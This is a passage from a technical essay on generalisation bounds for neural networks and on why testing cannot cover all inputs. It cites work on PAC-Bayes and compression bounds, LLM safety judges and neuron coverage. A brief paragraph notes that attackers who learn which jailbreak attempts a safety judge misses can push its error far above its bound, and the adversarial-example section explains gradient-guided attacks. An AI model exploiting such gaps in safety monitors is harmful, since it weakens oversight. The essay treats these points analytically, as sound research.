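The calculation fails if the developer used the same photographs to choose the network, because she may have picked one that happened to do well on them. The remedy is to make the bound hold for every network she could have chosen. Let there be $M$ of them, and allow each a probability $\delta/M$ of violating its bound. The chance that at least one does so is at most the sum of these probabilities, which is $\delta$. This step is called the union bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network in the class then satisfies

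$$R(f)\le \hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln M+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The bound covers all $M$ networks at once, including the one that training selects, so the developer can compute $\hat R$ on the training photographs. The table gives the square root at 95% confidence.

| What the developer chooses from | Labelled examples | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 10,000 | 1.2 |
| 100 networks | 10,000 | 1.9 |
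| All networks with an 80-bit description | 10,000 | 5.4 |
| All settings of a million 32-bit weights | 60,000 | 1,360 |

The last row has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible networks. The logarithm of this number is about 22 million, and dividing by 120,000 and taking the square root gives 13.6. An error rate can't be above 1, so the bound is true but vacuous. Bringing the gap down to five percentage points would take more than four billion labelled examples.

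The second row shows how much the bound weakens when 100 networks are tried on one test set, provided all 100 existed before the test. If the developer trains each new network after looking at the last one's score, she must count every network she might have ended up with, which may be far more than 100.

### Priors and descriptions

The developer can also divide $\delta$ unequally, giving each network $h$ a share $\delta P(h)$, where $P$ is a prior whose probabilities sum to at most 1. The $\ln M$ in the formula then becomes $\ln(1/P(h))$, so networks with higher prior probability get tighter bounds.

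In the example with three networks, a poor prior loosens the bound only a little. The three priors, which could change the Bayesian answer from "dog" to "cat", gave network 1 probabilities of 1/3, 0.8 and 0.1. With 10,000 photographs, the gaps for network 1 are 1.4, 1.3 and 1.6 points respectively, and all three bounds are valid. Even if a prior gave the network a probability of $10^{-100}$, the gap would be 10.8 points.

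Any code for writing down networks as strings of bits also defines a prior. If no string in the code is the beginning of another, the numbers $2^{-\text{length}}$ add up to at most 1, so they can serve as $P$. A network with a description of $L$ bits then has

$$R(h)\le \hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{L\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

This is a compression bound, so it is tighter for networks with shorter descriptions. Scorzato's epistemic complexity similarly favors short descriptions, but the compression bound needs no rule about measurable quantities to prevent tricks like "$\Xi=0$". Instead, the developer must fix the code before seeing the data, because someone who had already seen the trained network could invent a code that describes it in a single bit. A code written in terms of "grue" would be just as admissible as one written in terms of "green", but would give tight bounds to different networks.

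The networks in the class can share the same weights and differ only in the instructions they are given. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) keeps a language model fixed and treats the possible instructions as the class. The prior probability of each instruction is the probability that a language model assigns to it. In a hate speech recognition task, searching for a low bound produced the question "Is this hate speech?", with a bound of 46.8% and a test error of 11.2%. Searching for accuracy alone produced a long, specific question that did better on the training examples but had a higher test error of 14.1%. Its bound was vacuous because such an elaborate question had a very low prior probability.

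### Random labels and the first useful bounds

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed why a bound for a large network has to depend on more than the class of networks and the number of examples. They replaced the labels of a standard set of small images with random ones and trained ordinary image classifiers on the result. The networks learned the random labels perfectly but did no better than guessing on new images. A bound that applies equally to all settings of the weights has to hold for these networks too, so it has to be nearly vacuous for every network of that architecture, including one trained on the correct labels.

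A compression bound can distinguish between the two networks. The training set, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 images in ten classes. Describing 50,000 random labels takes about $50{,}000\times\log_2 10\approx166{,}000$ bits, and a network that reproduces them all can hardly have a shorter description. The bound on its gap is then 107 points, which is vacuous, as it should be. A network that learned something general from the correct labels may have a much shorter description, and a developer who finds that description gets a tighter bound.

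Finding one is hard, since training usually leaves every weight at some arbitrary value. PAC-Bayes theory offers a way round this by bounding the error of a random network drawn from a distribution $Q$, which the developer may choose after seeing the data. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give the standard theorem. For error rates, it is

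$$\mathop{\mathbb E}_{h\sim Q}R(h)\le \mathop{\mathbb E}_{h\sim Q}\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathop{\mathbb E}_{h\sim Q}\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)} .$$

If $Q$ puts all its probability on one network $h$, the KL term is $\ln(1/P(h))$, as in the compression bound. If $Q$ is uniform over $k$ networks with the same prior probability, the term is smaller by $\ln k$. The bound is therefore tighter when many neighbouring networks work about equally well, because the developer doesn't need to specify one of them exactly.

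Writing down a single weight in 32 bits adds 22 to the numerator. If instead the weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the network still works when the weight varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight adds only 1.8. At a standard deviation of 0.9, it adds 0.01. With a million weights and 60,000 examples, each weight must add only about 0.01 on average to get the gap down to 30 percentage points, so training must leave most of the weights almost as random as they were under the prior.

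In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. On MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, the bound was about 17% and the test error about 2.5%. By 2021, other researchers had lowered the bound to about 2.3%, with a test error of about 1.4%. Both results are for networks with randomly perturbed weights, so the bounds do not apply to a network deployed without the perturbation.

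### Describing only what training changed

Most developers today start from a network that someone else has already trained. This network can be part of the code if it existed before the new data, unlike an archive of exceptions chosen to fit those data. Only the changes to the network then need a description.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, November 2026) applied this idea to safety judges, which are language models that read a user's prompt and another model's response and decide whether the exchange is safe. One of the judges started from Llama Guard 3, which has eight billion weights in 32 layers. Training set a single number for each layer, and fixed random matrices turned that number into changes to the layer's weights. Rounded to two bits each, the 32 numbers take 64 bits, and a shared scale factor takes another 16,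 bringing the total to 80. The full description is somewhat longer because it must also record, for instance, its own length and the settings the developer chose.

The table compares their method with LoRA on a different judge, Qwen3Guard, which has eight billion weights. LoRA is the usual way to adapt a large model with limited computing resources. Errors are measured on test data, and the bounds hold with 95% confidence.

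| Benchmark | Labelled examples | LoRA: error | LoRA: bound | Compressed: error | Compressed: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 9.7% | 100% | 15.8% | 36.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 10.7% | 100% | 14.3% | 26.5% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 11.2% | 100% | 15.1% | 17.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.1% | 100% | 16.2% | 16.9% |

With enough data, the bound for the compressed judge is less than one percentage point above its test error. But the compressed judge always makes more mistakes than the LoRA judge, which has no such bound. On BeaverTails, a developer could instead measure the LoRA judge's 14.1% error on 10,000 held-out examples. Even after a correction for choosing the best of six LoRA settings, Hoeffding's inequality would then give a bound below 16%, which is lower than the compressed judge's bound.

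Lamb and colleagues made a similar comparison. Compression gave the tighter bound when the developer held back very little data, by up to 27 points on Egida. Held-out bounds were tighter once the developer set aside about 10% of the examples on the two smallest benchmarks, or 1% on Aegis. So compression is most useful when labels are so scarce that even 80 are hard to spare. They also argue that a held-out bound gives no insight into why a judge generalises, since two judges with equal errors get the same bound even if one takes a thousand bits to describe and the other a million. This is a good reason to study compression bounds, but it matters less to someone who just wants to know the error.

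The same approach works for models that learn to reason. Developers often train a language model by rewarding it when a program confirms its answer, as with sums or computer code. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) first trained a large adaptation this way, then trained a much smaller one to imitate it. The bound's penalty depends only on the length of the final description, not on the computation or the size of the model used to find it. The small adaptation was on average about 15,000 times more compressible and kept 84 to 97% of the large one's performance. In four domains, including mathematics and programming, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11% of the fine-tuned models' actual accuracy.

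These answers vary because the model picks each word at random according to its predicted probabilities. Zhu and colleagues therefore had to bound two differences, one between the training questions and new questions, and one between the sampled answers and the model's average over all possible answers. Generating more answers to the same questions can shrink the second difference, but shrinking the first requires more questions.

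### Language models trained from scratch

A language model trained from scratch has no older network to refer to, so its whole description counts toward the bound. Error rate is not very informative for text prediction, so researchers measure the model's loss in nats per token instead. A token is a word or part of a word, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of 14%. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11, so a bound of 11 or more is vacuous.

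Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, derived a bound for models with about 20 training tokens for every weight, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed amount of computation. The gap between the training loss and the expected loss is at most

$$\mathcal C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{\mathcal C}+\sqrt{2\mathcal C}+q .$$

$V$ is the number of possible tokens. $\mathcal C$ is essentially the length of the model's description, in nats, divided by the number of training tokens. $\Sigma$ measures how much the loss varies from token to token, and $q$ is the loss added by rounding the weights. The third term comes from mixing a little random guessing into the predictions, which caps the loss on any single token.

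Finzi and colleagues put in typical values. With three bits per weight, $\mathcal C$ is about 1/9, and the four terms are roughly 1.2, 0.03, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to about 1.8 nats per token. Adding a training loss of around 2 gives a bound of 3.8, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 2% for the correct token. This is much lower than the 14% that corresponds to the training loss, but a thousand times better than guessing. An older type of bound depends on the square root of $\mathcal C$, and would make the largest term about 2.6 instead of 1.2.

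Tokens in a text depend on one another, so they are not independent draws. Whole documents are closer to independent, but a large model has hundreds of times more weights than training documents. The bound therefore holds every context in the training text fixed and varies only the next token. It gives no guarantee for contexts outside the training text or for text the model writes itself. It also applies to the rounded model with the added guessing, not to the model people use.

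Finzi and colleagues also evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of models whose training data are public. The bound became tighter as the models grew, because the variation in the loss and the increase in loss caused by rounding both shrank while the ratio of weights to tokens stayed constant. This helps explain why larger models generalise well. Someone who only wants a model's expected loss can measure it on fresh documents.

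*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) achieves much shorter descriptions by recording how a model was trained, without listing its weights or its data. This model, called the student, generates candidate training examples from its own predictions. A stronger teacher model picks one, and the student trains on it. Anyone with the student's starting weights and the same random numbers can generate the same candidates, so the description only has to record which ones the teacher picked. When the two models make nearly the same predictions, almost any candidate will do, and recording the choice takes very few bits. For models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, the total is close to one bit per weight. In the calculation above, going from three bits per weight to one would cut the largest term from 1.2 nats to about 0.4. *Requential Coding* reports the tightest bounds so far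 for language models with billions of weights.

### Certifying a network through a simpler one

Some methods give a bound for the network itself, without compressing it or perturbing its weights. Bazinet and colleagues use a simpler network $h$ that already has a tight bound. Whenever the target network $f$ is wrong, either $h$ is wrong as well or the two disagree, so

$$R(f)\le R(h)+\Pr[f(X)\ne h(X)] .$$

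Estimating the last term requires only unlabelled inputs, which are usually easy to obtain. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this gave a bound of 17.4%, compared with a test error of 5.8%.

*Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reported an error bound of 23.1% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs of a thousand kinds of object. Its simple classifier uses DINOv2, a large network trained earlier without labels, to turn each photograph into a list of numbers called features. To classify a new photograph, the classifier finds the stored photographs with the most similar features, called neighbours, and takes their most common label. The researchers stored about 40,000 labelled photographs and tested it on the other 10,000. The error was 20.9%, and the remaining 2.2 points are a correction for the sample size and for trying seven numbers of neighbours.

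So the 23.1% is a held-out bound, from the same kind of calculation as the 1.2 points for the cat-and-dog classifier. It is low mainly because DINOv2's features are so good that a simple lookup gets four photographs in five right. The bound applies only to that lookup, not to other classifiers built on the same features.

For networks trained from scratch, Göring and colleagues extended the method with two disagreement terms. They trained five extra copies, each without a different fifth of the images. For each copy they measured three things:

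1. how often a lookup in the copy's features gives the wrong label on the images left out,
2. how often the lookup disagrees with the copy itself on those images,
3. how often the copy disagrees with the network trained on everything, using separate images without labels.

If the full network is wrong on an image, at least one of these three things must have happened, so the sum of the three rates, each with a correction for sample size, is an upper bound on its error rate. For ResNet-50, a larger version of ResNet-18, the bound on CIFAR-10 was 12.4% and the test error was 4.3%.

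The separate images were the 10,000 in the standard CIFAR-10 test set, which have labels. With those labels, applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the 4.3% test error gives a bound of 5.5%. The three-part method therefore makes sense as an error estimate only if new images are available but new labels are not.

It is more useful for finding out where errors come from. In one experiment, Göring and colleagues trained networks to read photographed house numbers and added a penalty that pushed apart the features of images with the same label. The networks still got nearly all the training images right, but their accuracy on new images fell towards the 10% expected from guessing, and the lookup failed too. As with random labels, high training accuracy was no guide to the error on new images, even though every label was correct this time.

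### Does a held-out bound assume a valid model?

Scorzato holds that a frequentist error estimate has value only if the model is valid. He considers this an especially serious problem for networks, because one more training step may produce a network that the earlier error analysis doesn't cover.

Some frequentist estimates depend on a valid model. For example, the textbook error bar on the slope of a fitted line assumes that the true relationship is a line plus noise, and it is misleading if the relationship is curved.

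A held-out bound makes no such assumption. Its proof uses only a list of zeros and ones recording whether the finished network was right on each example, and requires them to be independent draws with the same probability. Göring and colleagues applied their lookup method to an untrained network with random weights, which is an invalid model by any standard. The bound was 99.4%, an excellent estimate of the network's error, which was 99.0% on the ImageNet photographs.

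Scorzato's worry about further training is partly justified, because a test of one fixed network doesn't automatically apply to the network after another training step. But a union bound covers all the networks in its class at once, including any that further training might reach. A developer can also run the old and new networks on the same unlabelled photographs. If they agree on all of 10,000 fresh ones, then with 95% confidence they disagree on less than 0.03% of such photographs, so their error rates differ by less than that. Or she can repeat the test on the new network, which takes minutes for a classifier.

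Some theoretical guarantees do not cover the network at hand. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) use formal verification to limit how much replacing a training example can change the outcome of training. Their main theorem bounds the average gap between training error and true error over all the training sets that might have been drawn. The gap for a particular trained network may be larger.

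### What has to stay fixed

All of these bounds must account for any choice made using the data. For a held-out bound, the network must be complete before the test. For a compression bound, the code and the starting network must be independent of the sample. This independence can be hard to check when the starting network was trained on a large part of the internet, which may have included the benchmark. Lamb and colleagues say only that they are not aware of their benchmarks being in the training data of the models they adapted.

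The source of the inputs must stay fixed too. The bound for a safety judge applies to prompts from one population of users and responses from one model, which Lamb and colleagues call the generator. If the company changes the generator's weights, its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before every conversation), the way it samples words or the mix of user prompts, the bound no longer applies, even if the judge is unchanged. Recomputing the bound for the same judge takes little compute, because it needs only a single pass over labelled exchanges from the new source, but people have to label those exchanges first.

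A fresh labelled sample also simplifies the bound. Zhu and colleagues show that if the model was chosen independently of the new sample, the term for the model's description length drops out, leaving only a Hoeffding term. Göring and colleagues likewise recomputed their bounds with new labels for ImageNet-V2, a later collection of photographs. Neither result justifies applying an old bound to a new data source without labels from that source.

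A developer can reuse a test set for a while if only the network changes and the data source stays the same. Suppose a company releases a new version of its classifier every month for a year and tests all twelve on the same 10,000 photographs. If nobody lets the results influence later versions, a union bound limits the gap between test error and true error to 1.7 percentage points for all twelve, compared with 1.2 for a single version.

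A company controls its own weights and system prompts, so it can tell when they change. It has much less control over the prompts users send. The test distribution for a judge may include attempts to get round the safety rules, and the Egida benchmark consists entirely of such attempts. But the bound holds only while attackers send them in the same proportions. If attackers learn which attempts the judge misses and send more of those, its error rate can rise far above the bound even though neither the judge nor the generator has changed.

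## Why the inputs cannot all be covered

A bound on the uniform error would hold even against attackers who look for the inputs that a network gets wrong. To get one by testing, a developer would have to cover the whole input space. People use the word "coverage" for at least four different things:

1. The tests include every possible input.
2. Every possible input is close to one of the tests.
3. The tests run every path through a program, or activate every unit of a network.
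4. The tests include every condition that matters in use, such as night, snow or an unusual breed of dog.

Testing every input would determine the uniform error without further assumptions, provided we know the correct answers. Any weaker form of coverage leaves some inputs untested and requires an assumption about them.

### Counting the inputs

A network with two inputs of 8 bits each can receive only 65,536 different inputs, and a computer can run them all in under a second. The count grows very quickly from there. A picture of a handwritten digit in the MNIST collection has 28 by 28 pixels. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be

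$$2^{784}\approx10^{236}$$

possible pictures. A computer that had tested a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have finished about $4\times10^{26}$. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{1000}$, or about $10^{4{,}699}$, possible texts of 1,000 tokens.

Most of these inputs are junk, such as random speckle or strings of unrelated words, and a developer may not care about them. Even without them, too many inputs remain to cover. If only two of the 50,000 tokens made sense at each position, there would still be $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$, texts. For photographs, nobody has defined a sensible picture precisely enough to count how many there are.

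### Testing on a grid

Tests can tell us about the inputs between them if the functions involved don't change too quickly. A function $f$ has Lipschitz constant $K$ if

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le K\,\|x-x'\|$$

for every pair of inputs, so $K$ is a limit on how steep the function can be. Here the distance $\|x-x'\|$ is the largest change in any single input, and every input lies between 0 and 1.

Divide the range of each input into $n$ equal intervals, and test the network at the midpoint of every combination of intervals. No possible input is then further than $1/(2n)$ from a test. Suppose the network $f$ has constant $K_f$, the true function $u$ has constant $K_u$, and the error is at most $\varepsilon_0$ at every test. The difference between $f$ and $u$ can change by at most $K_f+K_u$ per unit of distance, so at every input

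$$|f(x)-u(x)|\le\varepsilon_0+\frac{K_f+K_u}{2n}.$$

With 50 points per axis and both constants equal to 1, the second term is 0.02. This gives a bound on the uniform error from a finite number of tests, but that number is too large to be practical when the input has many dimensions.

| Inputs to the network | Tests at 50 points per axis |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50 |
| 2 | 2,500 |
| 5 | $3\times10^{8}$ |
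| 15 | $3\times10^{25}$ |
| 784 | $10^{1{,}332}$ |

With five inputs, the tests are manageable if a computer can calculate the true answers, but they take ten years if each answer needs a one-second experiment. Halving the second term of the bound requires doubling $n$, which multiplies the number of tests by 32 for five inputs and by $10^{236}$ for 784.

The bound also needs values for the two constants. A developer can get an upper limit on $K_f$ from the weights, because each layer can stretch distances by at most a certain factor and the factors multiply. Seven layers that can each double a distance give a limit of 128, although the true $K_f$ may be much smaller. The value of $K_u$ is an assumption about the world. For the cat-and-dog classifier, $u$ could be the share of people who would call a picture a dog, which presumably changes gradually, but nobody knows at what rate.

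A developer might try to train a flatter network so that fewer tests are enough. Gottschling, Gawlikowski and Caprio (2026), in *Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification*, prove that this conflicts with accuracy when nearby inputs have different targets. In a simple case, two inputs lie a distance $r$ apart, their targets differ by $D$, and the network is within $\varepsilon$ of both targets. Its output must then change by at least $D-2\varepsilon$ over the distance $r$, so

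$$K_f\ge\frac{D-2\varepsilon}{r}.$$

For $D=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $r=0.05$, the constant is at least 16. A network with a smaller constant would have an error above 0.1 on at least one of the two inputs.

### When close inputs get different outputs

Adversarial examples show how steep a network can be. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a "dog" score of 0.99, but gives 0.01 to a copy in which no pixel has changed by more than a hundredth of the brightness range. Then $K_f$ is at least 98. To guarantee that the score differs by no more than 0.1 between any picture and the nearest test, the developer would need at least 490 points per axis. Each number in an ordinary digital photograph can take only 256 values, so the grid would be finer than the set of possible photographs, and relying on closeness would save no tests.

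This calculation applies the steepest slope to the whole input space. A developer who knew where the network was flat could use a coarser grid there, but she would first have to find the steep places.

Random testing is a poor way to find the small changes to a picture that reverse a classifier's label. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with every weight equal to 0.5 or −0.5. An attacker who knows the weights can move each pixel by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score, for a total change of $784\times0.5\times0.01=3.9$. If each pixel moves by 0.01 in a random direction, most of the changes cancel, and the typical total is $\sqrt{784}\times0.5\times0.01=0.14$. If reversing the label takes a change of 2, the attacker succeeds easily, while random noise would have to land about 14 standard deviations from its mean. A tester could try a million noisy copies of the picture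 and wrongly conclude that the classifier is stable around it. Many real networks behave roughly like weighted sums over small distances, and attack programs use the slope of the score at the picture to choose which way to move each pixel.

Scorzato argues that nobody can quantify how rare such pictures are in nature without describing the space of possible natural images. He adds that researchers have also found natural photographs with the same effect. His first point is too strong, because people can use a random sample of photographs from a source to put an upper limit on how often errors of any kind occur in that source, without describing the space. That limit no longer holds once someone searches for the errors instead of sampling at random.

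Closeness is also hard to define. Shifting a picture of a striped cat one pixel to the left may change thousands of pixel values a lot, yet the picture looks the same. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, list several ways to measure the distance between two images: by their pixels, by features that another network extracts, or by the values inside the network under test. Two images can be close by one of these measures and far apart by another.

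### Bumps between the samples

Perhaps a cleverer method than a grid could learn a function to a small uniform error with far fewer samples. The theorem of Berner and colleagues rules this out when the only thing known about the function is that some network of a given size computes it exactly. Any method that finds every such function of $d$ inputs to within $\varepsilon$ from $m$ samples must satisfy

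$$m\ge\left(\frac{\Omega}{32\,d\,\varepsilon}\right)^{d},$$

where $\Omega$ grows with the number of layers and the permitted size of the weights. This is the source of the figure of $10^{160}$ samples for 15 inputs.

The proof hides a bump where no sample falls. With $\sigma(z)=\max(z,0)$, three units are enough to make a bump in one dimension:

$$h(x)=\sigma(x-a+w)-2\,\sigma(x-a)+\sigma(x-a-w).$$

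This function is zero up to $a-w$, rises to a peak of height $w$ at $a$, falls back to zero at $a+w$ and stays there. For $d$ inputs, make one such function $h_i$ for each input and combine them:

$$b(x)=\sigma\big(h_1(x_1)+\dots+h_d(x_d)-(d-1)w\big).$$

No $h_i$ can exceed $w$, so the sum is large enough to give a positive result only if every $h_i$ is positive. The bump $b$ is therefore zero outside one small cube. Further layers can make the bump taller.

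With 15 inputs, cutting the range of each into thirds gives $3^{15}$, or about 14 million, cubes. A million samples leave at least 13 million of them empty. If every sample returns zero, the true function could be zero everywhere or have a bump in any one of the empty cubes. A learning method gets the same data in all these cases and must give the same answer, so in at least one case its error is at least half the height of the bump.

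Choosing each sample point based on earlier results doesn't help, because every result is zero until a sample hits the bump. Choosing the points at random doesn't help either. Any method leaves most cubes without a sample point, so it will probably miss a bump in a randomly chosen cube.

A bump in this example spans a third of the range of every input but fills only one 14-millionth of the input space. Missing the bump adds at most one 14-millionth of its height to the average error, but up to its full height to the uniform error. This is why estimates of the two errors can differ so much for the same network.

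The same reasoning applies to testing a finished network. If the true function might differ from the network by a bump, a million correct answers don't rule out a large error somewhere else.

Berner and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of samples needed, using little more than the grid argument. A network with limited weights has a limited slope, so a method can sample on a grid and use the nearest value. In the example with 15 inputs, this takes at most about $10^{243}$ samples, far more than the lower limit of $10^{160}$. They suspect that neither limit is the best possible, but both grow as $\varepsilon^{-d}$.

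Such bumps also turn up in practice. When Berner and colleagues trained a network on a wavy function of one variable, it was accurate nearly everywhere but badly wrong in a few narrow places. They then trained networks 8,640 times to imitate randomly generated networks with one or three inputs. In one case they examined closely, with 100 samples, the largest error was about ten times the average because the target had spikes between the samples. They leave open whether typical targets are as bad as the worst one in the class.

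### What knowledge of the target changes

The barrier depends on how little is known about the target function. In *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning*, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021) studied functions that networks can approximate well, meaning that the error falls quickly as the network grows. They proved that however well networks approximate these functions, the uniform error guaranteed from $m$ samples of a function with $d$ inputs cannot fall faster than $m^{-1/d}$. With 15 inputs, reducing that error tenfold takes at least $10^{15}$ times as many samples. For functions that polynomials approximate well, a suitable method gets the full benefit of the approximation from samples.

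*Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* extends the result to networks whose input is a function, such as the temperature along a rod at the start of an experiment. For these networks, the guaranteed uniform error does not fall as any fixed power of the number of samples.

Berner and colleagues state that knowledge of the target can remove the barrier. If an engineer knows that a polynomial approximates the target well, she can fit the polynomial to samples and then write it as a network. They add that this is very different from how people use deep learning, because it fixes most of the weights in advance.

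Adcock and Dexter (2020), in *The gap between theory and practice in function approximation*, compared neural networks with a method based on polynomials. On extremely smooth functions, networks with standard training typically reached no more than four digits of accuracy, while the polynomial method reliably reached six or seven. Adcock and Dexter also proved that some network and training procedure can match the polynomial method by imitating it. This procedure is no more accurate than the polynomials and, like them, does badly on functions with jumps, which networks with standard training can approximate to some accuracy. Its guarantee comes from the smoothness of the target function, and using a network does not strengthen it.

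Even rough knowledge of a target's structure can be more useful than any number of samples. Suppose a target with 784 inputs is known to be a sum of 784 separate functions, one for each input. The engineer can then vary one input at a time. At 50 points per axis, she needs about 39,000 measurements instead of $10^{1{,}332}$ to get a bound of the same size. Physics often supplies this kind of knowledge. For pictures of cats and dogs, the assumption would plainly be false, because how much a pixel contributes to "dog" depends on the pixels around it.

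### Paths through a program

A similar argument about coverage appeared before deep learning was common in science, and it concerned ordinary software. Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, observe that scientific programs are full of conditional statements, such as "if the mass is below 10 units, go to line 100". Each one with two outcomes can double the number of paths through the program. They assume one such statement for every ten lines, so a program of $M$ lines has

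$$2^{M/10}$$

paths. A program of 1,000 lines has about $10^{30}$. At one test per second, testing every path would take about four trillion times ten billion years, and many scientific programs have more than 50,000 lines.

Symons and Horner put the practical limit for testing every path at about 300 lines of code. They give the number of paths at that length as roughly $10^8$, but $2^{30}$ is closer to $10^9$, and that many tests would take 34 years at one per second. Correcting the figure lowers the limit by only about 30 lines. They conclude that nobody can, in general, know the distribution of errors in longer programs, and that this separates software-intensive science from earlier science.

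Hoeffding's inequality applies to tests on randomly drawn inputs whether the program has one path or $10^{30}$. Symons and Horner are therefore wrong to argue, in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* (2019), that conditional statements violate the assumptions of standard statistics, so that it cannot replace testing every path. They are right that long trial runs exercise only a tiny share of the paths, which matters when a rare path can do serious harm. In their examples, nobody needs to know how an airbag's software behaves at more than 300 miles per hour, but a pacemaker that enters an untested path might disturb the patient's heartbeat. Typical pacemaker software therefore has very few paths by design.

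Even testing every path would not prove a program correct. A line that divides by $x$ fails only when $x$ is zero, but zero takes the same path as every other value, so a test of that path can miss the error.

Angius (2014), in *Computational idealizations in software intensive science*, accepts the main argument but denies that it makes software a special case. He compares the impossibility of testing every path to the problem of induction, since scientists also accept a general law after observing a limited number of cases. Newton's theory is an example that supports this comparison. Symons and Horner count a single path through it, but physicists had tested that path only at low speeds, and it gives wrong answers at high speeds.

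Interpolating between tested inputs is still riskier for a program than for a physical formula. If the pendulum formula works for strings of 1.0 and 1.1 metres, it would be very surprising if it failed at 1.05, because nothing in the physics suggests a jump there. But a single "if" statement in a program can produce a jump at any value the programmer typed, whether intentionally or by mistake.

Networks fall between the two. The program that runs a network consists mostly of multiplications and additions in loops, so a single photograph can run every line. But each unit that computes $\max(z,0)$ acts like a conditional statement, since it is either off (zero) or on. A layer of 100 units can have as many as $2^{100}$ patterns of on and off, which is also the number of paths through the 1,000-line program. Fewer patterns are possible if the network has few inputs. With two inputs, each unit's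 boundary between on and off is a line in a plane, and 100 lines cut the plane into at most 5,051 pieces. With 100 or more inputs, all $2^{100}$ patterns may occur.

Within one pattern, such a network is a linear function, so $d+1$ suitably placed tests determine everything it computes there, which is not guaranteed for a path through a program. Covering all patterns would therefore be very informative about the network, if anyone could do it. For small networks, formal verification can sometimes cover them all with a proof.

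### Whether neuron coverage predicts faults

Nobody can test all the patterns, so researchers have proposed checking each unit separately. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test activates above some threshold. The 10,000 test images of MNIST activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units in three networks, which suggested that even a large test set leaves much of a network unexamined.

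Neuron coverage is a very coarse measure. If one photograph activates half of a network's 100 units and another activates the rest, coverage is 100% after trying only two of the $2^{100}$ possible patterns. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) likens neuron coverage to statement coverage in ordinary software, which measures only whether each statement has run at least once. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, describe several finer measures. One splits the range of values that each unit took during training into $k$ sections and counts how many the tests reach. With 10,000 units and 1,000 sections per unit, full coverage requires reaching ten million sections, which is harder, but the measure still treats every unit separately.

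A high coverage score is useful only if test sets with higher scores reveal more faults. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) examined this for five networks and four sets of images. They grouped mislabelled images by their features and the kind of mistake, and counted each group as one fault so that nearly identical mistakes would not be counted separately. On natural images, they found no correlation between a test set's coverage scores and the number of faults it revealed.

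Earlier studies had reported better results, but mostly with adversarial examples as the faults. Aghababaeyan and colleagues point out that a measure can respond to adversarial examples and still be unrelated to ordinary mistakes. They also explain why the comparison with software fails. Software testers assume that inputs that run the same code tend to succeed or fail together. Adversarial examples violate this assumption, since a correctly labelled picture and a mislabelled one can be almost identical.

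What did correlate with faults was the diversity of the images themselves. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used a separate network to turn each image into a list of features, and put the lists into the rows of a matrix $V$. Their best measure was

$$G=\det(VV^{\top}),$$

which is the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. For two images whose lists have length 1 and meet at an angle $\theta$, it equals $\sin^2\theta$: zero for identical features and one for features at right angles. This is a sensible way to choose which photographs to label first. It doesn't limit the error on photographs that nobody chose, and it relies on another network's idea of what makes two pictures different.

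Coverage may still help testers find defects. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, confirmed an earlier finding that searches guided by coverage are less effective than searches that follow the slope of the network's output. But retraining a network on the results of the slope-based search did not repair the defects that the coverage-guided search found. The two searches evidently find different kinds of defect, so testers may have reason to use both.

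Kim and colleagues defend the idea of coverage while criticising one of its newest versions. They argue that coverage and fault-finding are different properties, because a set of only odd cases may reveal many faults and still leave most ordinary inputs untested. This is a fair point about individual sets of tests, but it also rules out the most obvious way to validate a coverage score, which is to check whether higher-scoring sets find more faults. Kim and colleagues accept that a good coverage measure should ultimately lead to tests that catch most faults, but note that no comprehensive collection of real faults in networks exists to check this.

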